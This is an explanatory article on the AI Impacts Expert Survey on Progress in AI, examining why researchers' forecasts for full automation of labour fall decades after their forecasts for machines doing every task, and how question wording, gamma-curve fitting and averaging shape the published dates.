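# Inconsistent dates in expert forecasts of human-level AI: all tasks, all jobs and AI research

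## What the surveys asked, and how answers became dates

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals estimate when machines will be able to do various things that people now do. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Two of its questions are about human-level AI in the broadest sense, one about when machines will be able to do every task and the other about when they will be able to do every job. The researchers put the second date decades after the first, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. They also expect the job of AI researcher to be automated after machines can do every task. The published dates depend on the wording of the questions and a fair amount of statistics, as well as on what the researchers believe.

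### Who answered

| Round | Fielded | People invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | authors from six venues, at 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | authors from top AI venues | 1,580 | not in the announcement |

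The first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), targeted everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. In 2022 AI Impacts used the same two conferences but contacted only half of the researchers, because the rest were reserved for another survey team. The much larger 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), added four more venues and offered each participant $50. The most recent round was smaller. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 responses the year before.

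The response rate was 15%, so respondents may have differed from non-respondents. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of both groups. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to respond. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than the others did, so the sample probably leans slightly towards late dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote in October 2025, adds that on average 96% of people who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate, 90%, was for the question about the number of years until machines could do the job of AI researcher.

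None of this can do much to explain a conflict between the dates for all tasks and all jobs. AI Impacts chose at random who answered each question from one pool of respondents, so both groups share any slant in the pool.

### Two blocks of questions

The question about tasks concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. They were also to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do the work counts even if no employer ever buys it.

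This is a deliberately high bar. An earlier survey of AI experts, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues started from that definition, extended it to all tasks, and required that the machines be cheaper than human workers.

The question about jobs concerns "full automation of labour", or FAOL. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same jury-member exception and the same reminder about feasibility. FAOL is reached when every occupation meets that test, which the questionnaire also describes as the point when "machines could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The machines need not exist yet for FAOL, whereas the HLMI question is about the probability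 of HLMI "existing". Taken literally, that difference should make FAOL come before HLMI.

The blocks also differ in what comes before the key question. In the HLMI block a respondent read the definition, then an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and then gave three numbers. The FAOL block had no such assumption and took longer to reach its point:

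1. The respondent gave three numbers for each of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.
2. The respondent named an existing occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, and gave three numbers for that.
3. Only then did the respondent read the definition of FAOL and give three numbers for it.

Before respondents dated the full automation of labour (FAOL), they gave fifteen numbers about particular jobs, including three about the hardest job they could think of. In the 2022 questionnaire, these questions came before the section that defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for everyone and asks about its consequences, so the FAOL group had not yet seen the wording about tasks.

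Each respondent was randomly given one of the two blocks, and more people got HLMI than FAOL. In 2023 Grace and colleagues had 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL; in 2022 they had 461 and 202. The 2016 split was 259 to 97, before invalid answers were removed. The date for all jobs is therefore based on fewer than half as many people as the date for all tasks. The date for AI researcher also comes from the FAOL block, so the people who gave it did not give a date for HLMI.

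### Two ways of asking for a date

A forecaster who is unsure when an event will happen can give a cumulative distribution, a curve showing the probability that the event will have happened by each future year. The curve never falls, and the year it reaches 50% is the median year.

Respondents can't write down a whole curve in a survey, so AI Impacts asked for three points on it, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, the question named three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and respondents wrote how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. They might answer 10, 30 and 100 years. In the fixed-years format, they gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years, such as 10%, 30% and 60%.

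The fixed years were meant to be 10, 20 and 50, and for occupations and FAOL they were. The 40 in the HLMI question began as a typing error, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and later rounds kept it so that the results would stay comparable. (The published paper on the 2016 round gives the years as 10, 25 and 50, which does not match AI Impacts' own table of answers.)

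Half of the respondents got one format and half got the other, and each respondent kept the same format throughout the survey to limit confusion. The formats sample different points of the same curve, so a respondent with a settled opinion should give the same curve in either format. In practice, the fixed-years format yields later dates. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format is more accurate, and combined the two.

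### From three numbers to a curve

Grace and colleagues first discarded 555 answers in the 2023 data, from 206 people, in which the probability fell over time. Those answers were contradictory, because a milestone reached within 20 years has also been reached within 50. Where someone had evidently typed a calendar year, such as 2033, into a box for a number of years, they converted it. This kind of cleaning can catch a contradiction within one person's answer to one question, but not one between HLMI and FAOL, since nobody dated both.

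The next step turns each person's three points into a full curve. For this the survey teams used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Two numbers pick out one member of the family, a shape k and a scale θ, the latter in years. The probability density at t years from now is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k),

where Γ(k), the gamma function, is a constant that makes the total probability come to 1. The cumulative curve F(t) is the area under f from now until t. A larger θ stretches the curve over more years. A larger k holds it near zero for longer, relative to its median, before it climbs.

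Fitting by least squares means choosing the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the probability on the curve and the probability in the answer at the three points.

An invented respondent who gets the HLMI question in 2023, in the fixed-probabilities format, gives 10 years for a 10% chance, 30 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve has a k of about 1.53 and a θ of about 26.6 years. It misses all three points slightly, giving 13% at 10 years, 47% at 30 and 94% at 100. The curve crosses 50% after about 32 years, so the analysis uses 2055 as this person's even-odds year, although their own answer implied 2053.

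The last step is to average the curves of all respondents from both formats. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the result the aggregate forecast. For each future year, it is the mean of the probabilities on the individual curves. The abstract and the headlines give the year in which this mean curve reaches 50%.

That date can differ from the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three respondents' curves stand at 90%, 60% and 0% in some year. The mean is 50%, so this is the group's median year, although one respondent thinks the milestone almost certain by then and another gives it no chance. AI Impacts warns readers of the 2016 paper about this use of "median". For HLMI in that round, the middle answer in the fixed-probabilities format was 40 years, while the mean curve, which combines answers from both formats, reached 50% after 45 years.

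### What the fitted curves leave out

A curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three arbitrary points, so the invented respondent's even-odds year moved, though only by two years. The misfit grows when someone's three answers have a shape that no gamma curve has, such as a fair chance of a breakthrough very soon and otherwise a wait of centuries.

A more serious limitation is that the method cannot represent a belief that a milestone may never happen, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. Some respondents did write "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years. In 2022 the analysts replaced these entries with the largest number of years any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100,000,000 years. Grace and colleagues report that the choice of upper bound made no difference to their analysis. This is plausible for a person who wrote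 "never" in all three boxes, because the curve then stays near 0% for any date of interest, which is roughly what the person meant.

Treating "never" as 100,000,000 years works less well for someone who thinks a milestone will probably come but may not. For example, a respondent might put a 10% chance on FAOL within 20 years and a 50% chance within 60, but write "never" in the third box because they would not go as high as 90% for any date. The least-squares curve passes through the first two points and reaches 90% after about 135 years. At 100,000,000 years it is at 100% instead of 90%, but the total error is still small because the curve matches the other two points exactly. The fitted curve therefore loses the respondent's view that FAOL may never happen. The fixed-years format also loses this view, because it has no box for the distant future.

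It also makes the forecast beyond the last year named depend on the fitted curve. This matters little for a milestone that most people expect within a few decades, but it matters a good deal for FAOL, whose median year was more than fifty years ahead in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. Suppose a respondent gives FAOL no chance within 10 or 20 years and a 3% chance within 50. Gamma curves with k = 6 and k = 3 can both pass through 3% at 50 years. At 20 years they differ by about a fifth of a percentage point, which is too small a difference for anyone's opinion to distinguish between them. But the first reaches 50% after about 120 years and the second after about 200. For respondents like this one, the fitted date for the automation of all labour depends as much on the choice of curve as on their answers.

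## The order in which the milestones must come

Forecasts that give two events different dates conflict only if the events are linked. HLMI and FAOL are linked if machines that can do every task can also do every job, so how serious the conflict is depends on how far that is true.

### Coherence and the ordering constraint

Forecasters usually give probabilities for a few events but not for combinations of those events. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, define such a set of probabilities as coherent if at least one probability distribution over all possible futures agrees with every one of them. Such a distribution gives each possible future a weight, and the weights total 100%.

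One of their examples has three statements: atmospheric carbon dioxide is above some threshold; if it is above that threshold, Arctic summers are ice-free; and Arctic summers are ice-free. Nobody can coherently be certain that the first two are true and the third is false, because no possible future fits that combination. Three statements about AI have the same structure: HLMI has been achieved; if HLMI has been achieved, so has FAOL; and FAOL has been achieved.

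The ordering constraint follows directly. If reaching milestone A implies that milestone B has been reached, then for every date t

P(B by t) ≥ P(A by t).

If A happens by 2050 in some future, B does too, so B must be at least as probable as A by that year. The same is true for every other date, so the median year for B can't be later than the median year for A. Two forecasts can have their median years in the right order and still be inconsistent, because their probability curves may cross at some other date.

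The forecasts are coherent if neither curve ever falls and B's curve is never below A's. We can show this by pairing the years in which the two curves reach 1%, 2%, and so on up to 100%, and treating each pair as one possible future. In every pair, B comes no later than A. The constraint therefore allows A to follow B by any interval, whether a day or a century.

For the three milestones the constraint is

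P(AI researcher by t) ≥ P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

AI research should become automatable first, or at the same time as the rest, and HLMI should come last. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 50% chance by some year but FAOL only 20% by the same year. They must then give at least a 30% chance to having HLMI without FAOL by that year, which is three fifths of the 50% they gave HLMI. Their forecasts are coherent only if they think that, if machines can do every task by then, there will probably still be an occupation that no machine could do better and more cheaply than people.

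Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, which loosens the constraint slightly. To be consistent, a forecaster who sees a 90% chance of avoiding such a disruption and gives HLMI a 50% chance must give FAOL at least 45% (0.9 × 0.5), rather than 50%.

### From every task to every job

In the paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues called the two questions "logically similar". They are more careful in the paper on the 2023 round, where they write that an occupation might naturally be a complex task, a collection of tasks, or something closely connected with one of these, so HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close. If HLMI only suggests that FAOL is close, FAOL could still come a little later, which the ordering constraint rules out.

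If an occupation is just a long and complicated task, then machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The questionnaire supports this reading, because its definition of FAOL uses the phrase "carry out the task" to refer to doing the occupation.

If an occupation only consists of tasks, the argument needs three premises:

1. Every occupation consists entirely of tasks.
2. Combining those tasks, which includes deciding what to do when and passing results from one to the next, is itself a task.
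3. If machines do each of these tasks better and more cheaply than people, the combining included, they also do the whole occupation better and more cheaply.

The second premise matters because the definition of HLMI uses the plural "machines". A different machine might be best at each task, and since the machines must be unaided, no human may link them.

Some jobs carry open-ended responsibility. A headteacher's contract lists duties, but much of the work is noticing what needs to be done and answering for how the school turns out. "Run this school for a year" is a task only in a very broad sense. If a task needs a definite starting point and a test of success, some of the headteacher's work is not a task at all, and the first premise fails. The second premise is doubtful too, because combining the tasks is the most open-ended part of the job. Responsibility also has a legal side, since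 parents and courts want a person they can hold to account. This is less of a problem because it is either an advantage of being human or an obstacle to adoption, and AI Impacts told respondents to disregard both.

Machines can be cheaper than a person for each task in a job but more expensive for the whole job. Suppose a caretaker does ten small tasks in a building. Getting someone to the building costs $25, and each task then costs $15 in wages. Ten specialised machines can do the tasks for $30 each. A machine is cheaper for any single task, since sending a person would cost $40, but the caretaker can do all ten for $175, while the machines would cost $300.

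| | Caretaker | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| One job on its own | $40 | $30 |
| All ten jobs | $175 | $300 |

The machines are cheaper for each job on its own but much more expensive for all ten together, because the caretaker makes one trip for all of them. The third premise fails here, but only if "more cheaply" means cheaper than hiring a person for that job alone. Once the caretaker is in the building, one more job costs $15, and the machines are not cheaper than that. Also, if "do all ten" counts as a task, these machines have not reached HLMI.

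The same can happen with quality. Suppose a job has twenty steps, and a machine gets each one right 97% of the time and a person 95%. If mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the machine completes all twenty without error in 54% of attempts and the person in 36%, so the machine is also better at the whole job. But a person who does the whole job may notice and fix earlier mistakes. If people repair half of their mistakes this way, they finish without a remaining error in 60% of attempts and beat the machine, although it is better at every step. A defender of the argument can answer that catching earlier mistakes is one of the tasks of the job, so a machine that is worse at it falls short of HLMI. That is a good answer if "task" is defined broadly enough to include such checking.

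People value some jobs because a human does them. Chess programs have long been stronger than the best players, yet audiences still follow human grandmasters. The job of chess professional has been automatable for years if we ignore this human appeal, but may never be if we count it. The milestones must come in the same order either way, as long as the forecaster treats tasks and jobs alike, as AI Impacts asked. That order is not guaranteed if the forecaster ignores human appeal for tasks but counts it for jobs.

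### Readings that break the implication

The hard cases mostly turn on how much the word "task" covers.

| What "task" means | Does HLMI imply FAOL? |
|---|---|
| Any piece of work, however long or loosely specified | Yes, because an occupation is a task |
| A bounded piece of work with a clear test of success | Not for open-ended jobs; for others, only if premises 2 and 3 hold |
| Mental work only | Not for surgeons, plumbers or anyone else who works with their hands |
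| A separate item of the kind found on a list or in a test | Not if the job involves anything beyond the items |

Studies of automation often work with the last kind. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and had experienced workers evaluate how language models did on them, collecting over 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend persists, they expect models to succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, at "minimally sufficient quality".

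That standard is well below "better than human workers", and the tasks are separate items that exclude physical work. If a job required twenty of them and failures were independent, a machine with an 88% success rate on each would complete all twenty only about 8% of the time. Someone who pictures tasks like these could reasonably expect machines to master them all long before every job.

The definition of HLMI covers "every task" without limiting size or kind, so the broadest reading fits it best. On that reading, FAOL can't come later than HLMI. How respondents understood the definition is an empirical question.

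The implication also fails if FAOL means more than feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the survey's FAOL estimate as one that requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". This contradicts the questionnaire, but if the question can be misread in a review written for decision-makers, a respondent working quickly through a survey could misread it too. Under that reading, a long lag after HLMI is consistent, since employers may be slow to buy machines that already work.

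### Why the AI-researcher constraint is harder to escape

FAOL implies the AI-researcher milestone by definition, because AI researcher is one of the occupations it covers. The same is true of every other job in the FAOL block, whatever one believes about tasks. FAOL therefore cannot be more probable by a given date than the automation of any of these jobs.

The inference from HLMI to the AI-researcher milestone also depends on the premises about tasks, but they need to hold for only one occupation. A single other job that resists automation, such as a headteacher's, would block the inference from HLMI to FAOL but not the one from HLMI to the AI-researcher milestone.

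Most of the difficulties also don't apply to AI research. Much of it happens on computers, so a forecaster who thinks of tasks as mental work still has to count it. Few people value a research result because a human produced it. One of the narrow tasks that Grace and colleagues listed in 2023 covers a large part of the job. The AI is given a one-sentence research question in machine learning and must, with no further human input, conduct a study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept. Two other tasks were replicating a published machine-learning study and improving an existing language model by further training.

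That list omits choosing the research question and deciding when to abandon a line of work. To date the AI research milestone after HLMI without contradiction, a forecaster would have to argue mainly from parts of the job like these, claiming either that they are not tasks or that machines could be better at each part and still worse at the whole. That view is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with "every task" in the definition of HLMI.

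### One person or two groups

Incoherence is a property of a single set of probabilities, normally one person's. No respondent dated both HLMI and FAOL, so none contradicted themselves on that pair. If one group's average conflicts with another's, the most direct description is that the groups are inconsistent with each other.

Because researchers were assigned to the two blocks of questions at random, a reversal too large to be due to chance implies that some researchers would answer the two blocks out of order. If every researcher would keep the milestones in order when given both blocks, the average over the whole pool would be in order too, and two random samples from it could show the reverse only by chance.

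The gap between the averages also gives a minimum for how many researchers answered in the wrong order. Suppose the whole pool's average probabilities at some date were 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL, a gap of 30 points. One researcher's gap can be at most 100 points, and it is zero or negative for anyone who keeps the order. So at least 30% of the pool would have to give answers in the wrong order.

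This still does not show that 30% of researchers hold incoherent beliefs. They would have answered two blocks with different wording and different lead-in questions, and might have corrected themselves if they had seen the two side by side. Some may have understood "task" narrowly, so their answers break the constraint as AI Impacts worded it but their beliefs do not.

The same respondents dated both FAOL and AI researcher in one sitting. If one of them gives AI researcher a lower probability than FAOL for the same year, their answers are incoherent, and this would be visible in the individual data. Different respondents dated HLMI, so a conflict between AI researcher and HLMI is again a conflict between groups.

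### Why pooling keeps the order

Could the conflict be an artefact of merging hundreds of forecasts into one? Pooling by itself can't produce it. Take three invented respondents who each give a probability for all three milestones by the same year:

| | HLMI | FAOL | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 10% | 60% | 70% |
| Respondent 2 | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Respondent 3 | 55% | 55% | 95% |
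| Mean | 35% | 53% | 72% |
| Median | 40% | 55% | 70% |

Each respondent keeps the order, and so do the mean and the median. The mean does because if every number in one column is at least as large as the number beside it in another, its total is at least as large too. The median also does, even though a different respondent supplies it in each column. A median of 40% for HLMI means that at least two of the three respondents gave HLMI 40% or more. Those two must also have given FAOL 40% or more, so the median for FAOL can't be lower than 40%. The same reasoning works for any number of respondents and at every date.

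Dietrich and List show how much freedom there is in combining forecasts when the events form a chain in which each implies the next. They construct a rule that takes a weighted average of the probabilities and then squares it. Squaring the means in the table gives about 12%, 28% and 51%. These are strange forecasts for this group, but they stay in the same order because the larger of two probabilities also has the larger square.

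The median is much less reliable for probabilities that have to add up to 100%. In the 2022 round, AI Impacts asked each respondent to divide 100% among five possible long-run impacts of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The medians were 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 60%. The means were 24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14%, which add up to 99% because of rounding. Grace and colleagues report medians that add up to 75% for a separate 2019 survey of AI researchers.

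This can happen even if no respondent made a mistake. If three people each put 80% on a different one of three outcomes and 10% on each of the others, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the medians add up to 30%. Dietrich and List prove that, for lists of exclusive outcomes like the five in this question, only weighted averages always give coherent probabilities while meeting two conditions: the pooled probability of each outcome depends only on what individuals said about that outcome, and anything everyone is certain of stays certain. The median meets both conditions but is not a weighted average, so it won't always give a coherent result.

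The aggregate forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are means, so they keep whatever order the individual curves have. But fitting those curves can reverse the median years of a respondent whose answers were in order. Suppose a respondent in the fixed-years format gives HLMI 1%, 6% and 25% at 10, 20 and 40 years, and FAOL 14%, 19% and 30% at 10, 20 and 50 years. These answers are consistent with the constraint, and FAOL is more probable at both of the dates the questions share. However, the HLMI answers rise steeply and the FAOL answers slowly, and the gamma curves continue those trends. The fitted curve for HLMI reaches 50% after a little over 60 years, and the one for FAOL after more than 150. Such a reversal is much less likely in the fixed-probabilities format, because respondents name the 50% year themselves.

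## Full automation of labour dated decades after machines can do every task

If machines that can do every task can also do every job, full automation of labour (FAOL) cannot come after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In all four rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the researchers' aggregate forecast for FAOL was 56 to 104 years later than their forecast for HLMI.

| Round | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
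|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | – | – | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three rounds come from the paper on the 2023 survey, in which Grace and colleagues compare the rounds. The announcement of the 2024 results on the AI Impacts website has no dates, so those in the last row come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site that covered the results after AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Portfolio gave no 10% years.

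Portfolio reports that for the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before, and 2,052 people (10%) responded. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

Two of the dates in the table appear elsewhere with slightly different values. The 2016 date for FAOL also appears as 2136. In the paper on that round, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point 122 years ahead, which gives 2138, but the abstract rounds this to 120 years, and 2136 is probably 2016 plus the rounded number. The paper on the 2023 round has 2138 in its table and 2136 in its text. For HLMI in 2022, AI Impacts originally reported a wait of 36.6 years, which gives 2059, the date also found in Portfolio.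 The later paper gives 2060, although it lists the wait as 37 years. This looks like a rounding difference, and one year hardly affects a gap of about a century.

The dates are already in the wrong order at the 10% probability level. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within four years and FAOL the same chance within 14 years.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has narrowed since 2022 as both dates have moved closer to the present, but it has grown relative to the time remaining. In the 2016 survey, the wait for FAOL, counted from the survey year, was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI. That ratio rose to 3.7 in 2022, 3.9 in 2023 and 4.1 in 2024.

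In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia and those who had taken it in North America both expected FAOL more than 70 years after HLMI. The first group expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, and the second expected them in 74 and 169 years. The FAOL groups were very small, since only 97 people in total answered that question.

### The 2023 answers before any curve fitting

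All of these dates come from fitted gamma curves, so the fitting could in principle have created the gap or made it larger. The answers in the fixed-years format allow a check, because everyone in that half of the sample gave probabilities for a set of named years. AI Impacts has made the anonymised answers to the 2023 survey public. The mean probabilities in this format were:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Within 50 years |
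|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 18.3% | 34.7% | 54.6% | not asked |
| FAOL | 6.0% | 12.3% | not asked | 24.7% |

These averages don't involve a gamma curve, but they still put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) in the wrong order. Respondents gave HLMI about three times the probability of FAOL at both 10 and 20 years. They even gave HLMI by 2043 a higher probability than FAOL by 2073.

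The averages also give a rough estimate of the lag without extrapolating beyond the years in the question. The average probability of FAOL reaches 24.7% after 50 years. Linear interpolation between the HLMI averages at 10 and 20 years gives the same probability for HLMI after about 14 years. At that probability, the forecast from researchers asked about jobs is about 36 years later than the forecast from those asked about tasks.

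Chance does not plausibly explain the 22.4-point difference between the HLMI and FAOL probabilities at 20 years. In this format, 837 people gave usable answers on HLMI, and roughly half of the 774 people who dated FAOL would have had it too. Because probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, answers can spread only so far around a given average. Even with the widest possible spread, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one random sample to another, is only about 2.3 percentage points.

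For HLMI, the fitted curves agree well with the raw averages. In the fixed-years format, a straight line between the averages at 20 and 40 years crosses 50% after about 35 years, and Grace and colleagues get 34 years from the fitted curves. In the fixed-probabilities format, the aggregate reached 50% after 17 years, and the two formats together give 24 years, or 2047. The median year for FAOL can't be checked this way, because the average was still below 25% at the latest year respondents were asked about.

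### How many researchers would contradict themselves

Nobody answered both questions, but the averages imply a minimum share of researchers who would break the ordering constraint if they did, by giving HLMI a higher probability than FAOL. At 20 years, the average probability is 0.347 for HLMI and 0.123 for FAOL, a gap of 0.224. One person's two probabilities can differ by at most 100 percentage points, so at least about 22% of researchers would break the constraint. At 10 years the minimum is about 12%.

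The longest horizon is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, but the two can still be compared. FAOL is at least as probable within 50 years as within 40, so the extra decade can only make the answers look more consistent. The minimum is 0.546 − 0.247 = 0.299, or about 30%.

This is arithmetic on the survey's averages and not a result from AI Impacts. It rests on two assumptions:

- Random assignment made the groups comparable, so each group's average is a good estimate of what the whole pool would have answered. With the widest possible spread of answers, the usual 95% margin of error would lower the two minimums to about 18% and 24%.
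- The researchers would answer the two blocks as separate questionnaires, just as the actual respondents did.

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to rule out a major disruption to science. Allowing for a 10% chance of such a disruption would lower the minimums only to 21% and 27%.

The true share is probably much higher than the minimum. It could be as low as 22% at 20 years only if every researcher who broke the constraint was certain that HLMI would have arrived by then and FAOL would not, while everyone else gave the two the same probability. Few people hold such views. If those who broke the constraint did so by 50 percentage points on average, they would make up at least 45% of all researchers at 20 years, and at least 60% in the comparison of 40 years with 50. The averages at 20 years would also fit a pool in which every researcher put HLMI 22 percentage points above FAOL.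 Distinguishing these cases would require asking the same people both questions.

### Why the FAOL date moves so much

The median year for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier each time, by 1, 13 and 5 years.

The large drop in 2023 came only about fourteen months after the previous survey. Grace and colleagues tested it using the fixed-probabilities format, in which people name the year they give a 50% chance. They compared trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers at both ends. The forecast wait for HLMI was about 12 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (95% confidence interval 8 to 17 years), and the wait for FAOL was about 38 years shorter (13 to 62 years). Forecasts for FAOL almost certainly did shift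 earlier, but the size of the shift is very uncertain.

The venues added in the 2023 survey explain little of it. The 50% dates of researchers who had published at the two original conferences differed from other respondents' by about six years for FAOL and three months for HLMI.

The FAOL date is volatile partly because the FAOL curve rises so slowly. In the 2023 survey, it took 79 years to climb from 10% to 50%, an average of about half a percentage point a year. The HLMI curve made the same climb in 20 years, or two points a year. If respondents became more optimistic and every curve rose by five points, then at those average slopes the median year would move two and a half years earlier for HLMI and ten years earlier for FAOL.

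The other part is disagreement. When AI Impacts published the 2023 results, it pointed out that respondents disagreed a lot on both milestones. Their forecasts of the probability of FAOL by 2080 and 2100 cluster towards the two ends of the scale. (The fixed-years questions stopped at 2073, so for half of the sample these later probabilities are read from the fitted curves.) An average of around 50% therefore mostly means that about half of the respondents are fairly sure FAOL will have arrived and the other half are fairly sure it won't have.

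The median year is then roughly the year by which half of the respondents have gone from "almost certainly not yet" to "almost certainly". In a small sample, that year depends a lot on who is in the sample. The table below shows how much, in the extreme case where every respondent gives a probability of either 0% or 100%. The margin in points is the usual 95% margin of error for the average probability at the median year. The margin in years converts it using the average slope of that round's curve between 10% and 50%.

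| Round | FAOL answers | Margin in points | Margin in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 97 | ±10 | about ±25 |
| 2022 | 202 | ±7 | about ±20 |
| 2023 | 774 | ±3.5 | about ±7 |

These margins are rough. Real answers are less extreme than 0% and 100%, which makes the margins too wide, but the curves may be flatter around 50% than lower down, which would make the margins too narrow. On these figures, the move from 2138 to 2164 could easily be chance, so it does not show that researchers became more sceptical about automation between 2016 and 2022. The fall from 2164 to 2116 is too large to be chance, which agrees with the test by Grace and colleagues. The same calculation for HLMI in 2023, with 1,714 answers and a much steeper curve, gives a margin of only about a year.

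### What a median year beyond 2100 rests on

In 2023, the fixed-years version of the question about full automation of labour (FAOL) asked about 2033, 2043 and 2073. The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2116, 43 years after the last of those dates. The gap was 92 years in 2022 and 72 years in 2016.

At least half of the respondents in this format gave FAOL less than a 50% chance of happening within 50 years (by 2073), so their 50% years come entirely from the gamma curve. The mean answer for that period was 24.7%. At least half of a group must give the median answer or higher, so the median of a set of probabilities cannot be more than twice the mean. The median here was therefore at most 49.4%.

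Respondents in the fixed-probabilities format named a year for 50%, but the other half of the aggregate is extrapolated and has equal weight. If the curves in the fixed-years half were ten percentage points higher in 2116, the combined average would be five points higher and, at its average slope, would reach 50% about ten years sooner. Fitting a different family of curves could plausibly make that much difference for respondents who said only that FAOL was unlikely within 50 years.

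Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. The years asked about for HLMI in 2023 extend past the median, so the fitting mostly fills in between answers, but it has to supply the second half of many respondents' FAOL forecasts.

The 2116 date and the 69-year gap are imprecise measures of what researchers believe because they depend on extrapolation. The wrong order and a lag of more than three decades do not depend on it, since both also appear at 10% and in the raw averages.

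### A third estimate, from past progress

AI Impacts designed the question about full automation of labour (FAOL) as another way of asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). According to its description, the 2016 questionnaire approached the date of HLMI in three ways: by asking about it directly, about the automation of all occupations, and about recent progress in AI, from which a date could be extrapolated.

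The third approach avoids asking anyone to predict a date. In the 2023 survey it worked like this:

1. The respondent named the area of AI they had worked in for the longest, and said how long they had worked in it.
2. They estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, starting from where it stood when they began.
3. The analysts assumed that progress would continue at the same rate and calculated when the area would reach human level.

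Suppose someone has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the field has covered a fifth of the distance to human-level performance in that time. At that rate, the remaining four fifths would take another 20 years.

The median projection in 2023 was 19 years. The direct question gave 24 years for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the question about full automation of labour (FAOL) gave 93 years.

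| Method, 2023 round | Years from the survey |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating past progress | 19 |
| Asking about every task (HLMI) | 24 |
| Asking about every job (FAOL) | 93 |

Grace and colleagues call 19 years an overestimate because the method ignores acceleration. In 2023, 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. The projection is also too long if the analysts did not subtract the years each person had already worked. The formula in the paper divides the years worked by the fraction of the distance covered, which gives the time from when the person started, not from the date of the survey. In the example, it gives 25 years instead of 20.

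The 19-year figure is also hard to interpret for other reasons. It is the median of separate projections for many areas of research, while the other two figures come from averaged probability curves. An area might be an ability, such as recognising speech, or a method, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. As Grace and colleagues point out, no particular share of these areas has to reach human level before machines can do every task. One very successful method might be enough, even if most other areas were still far behind. Or half of the areas could reach human level while machines still could not do many tasks, including some that no area of research covers.

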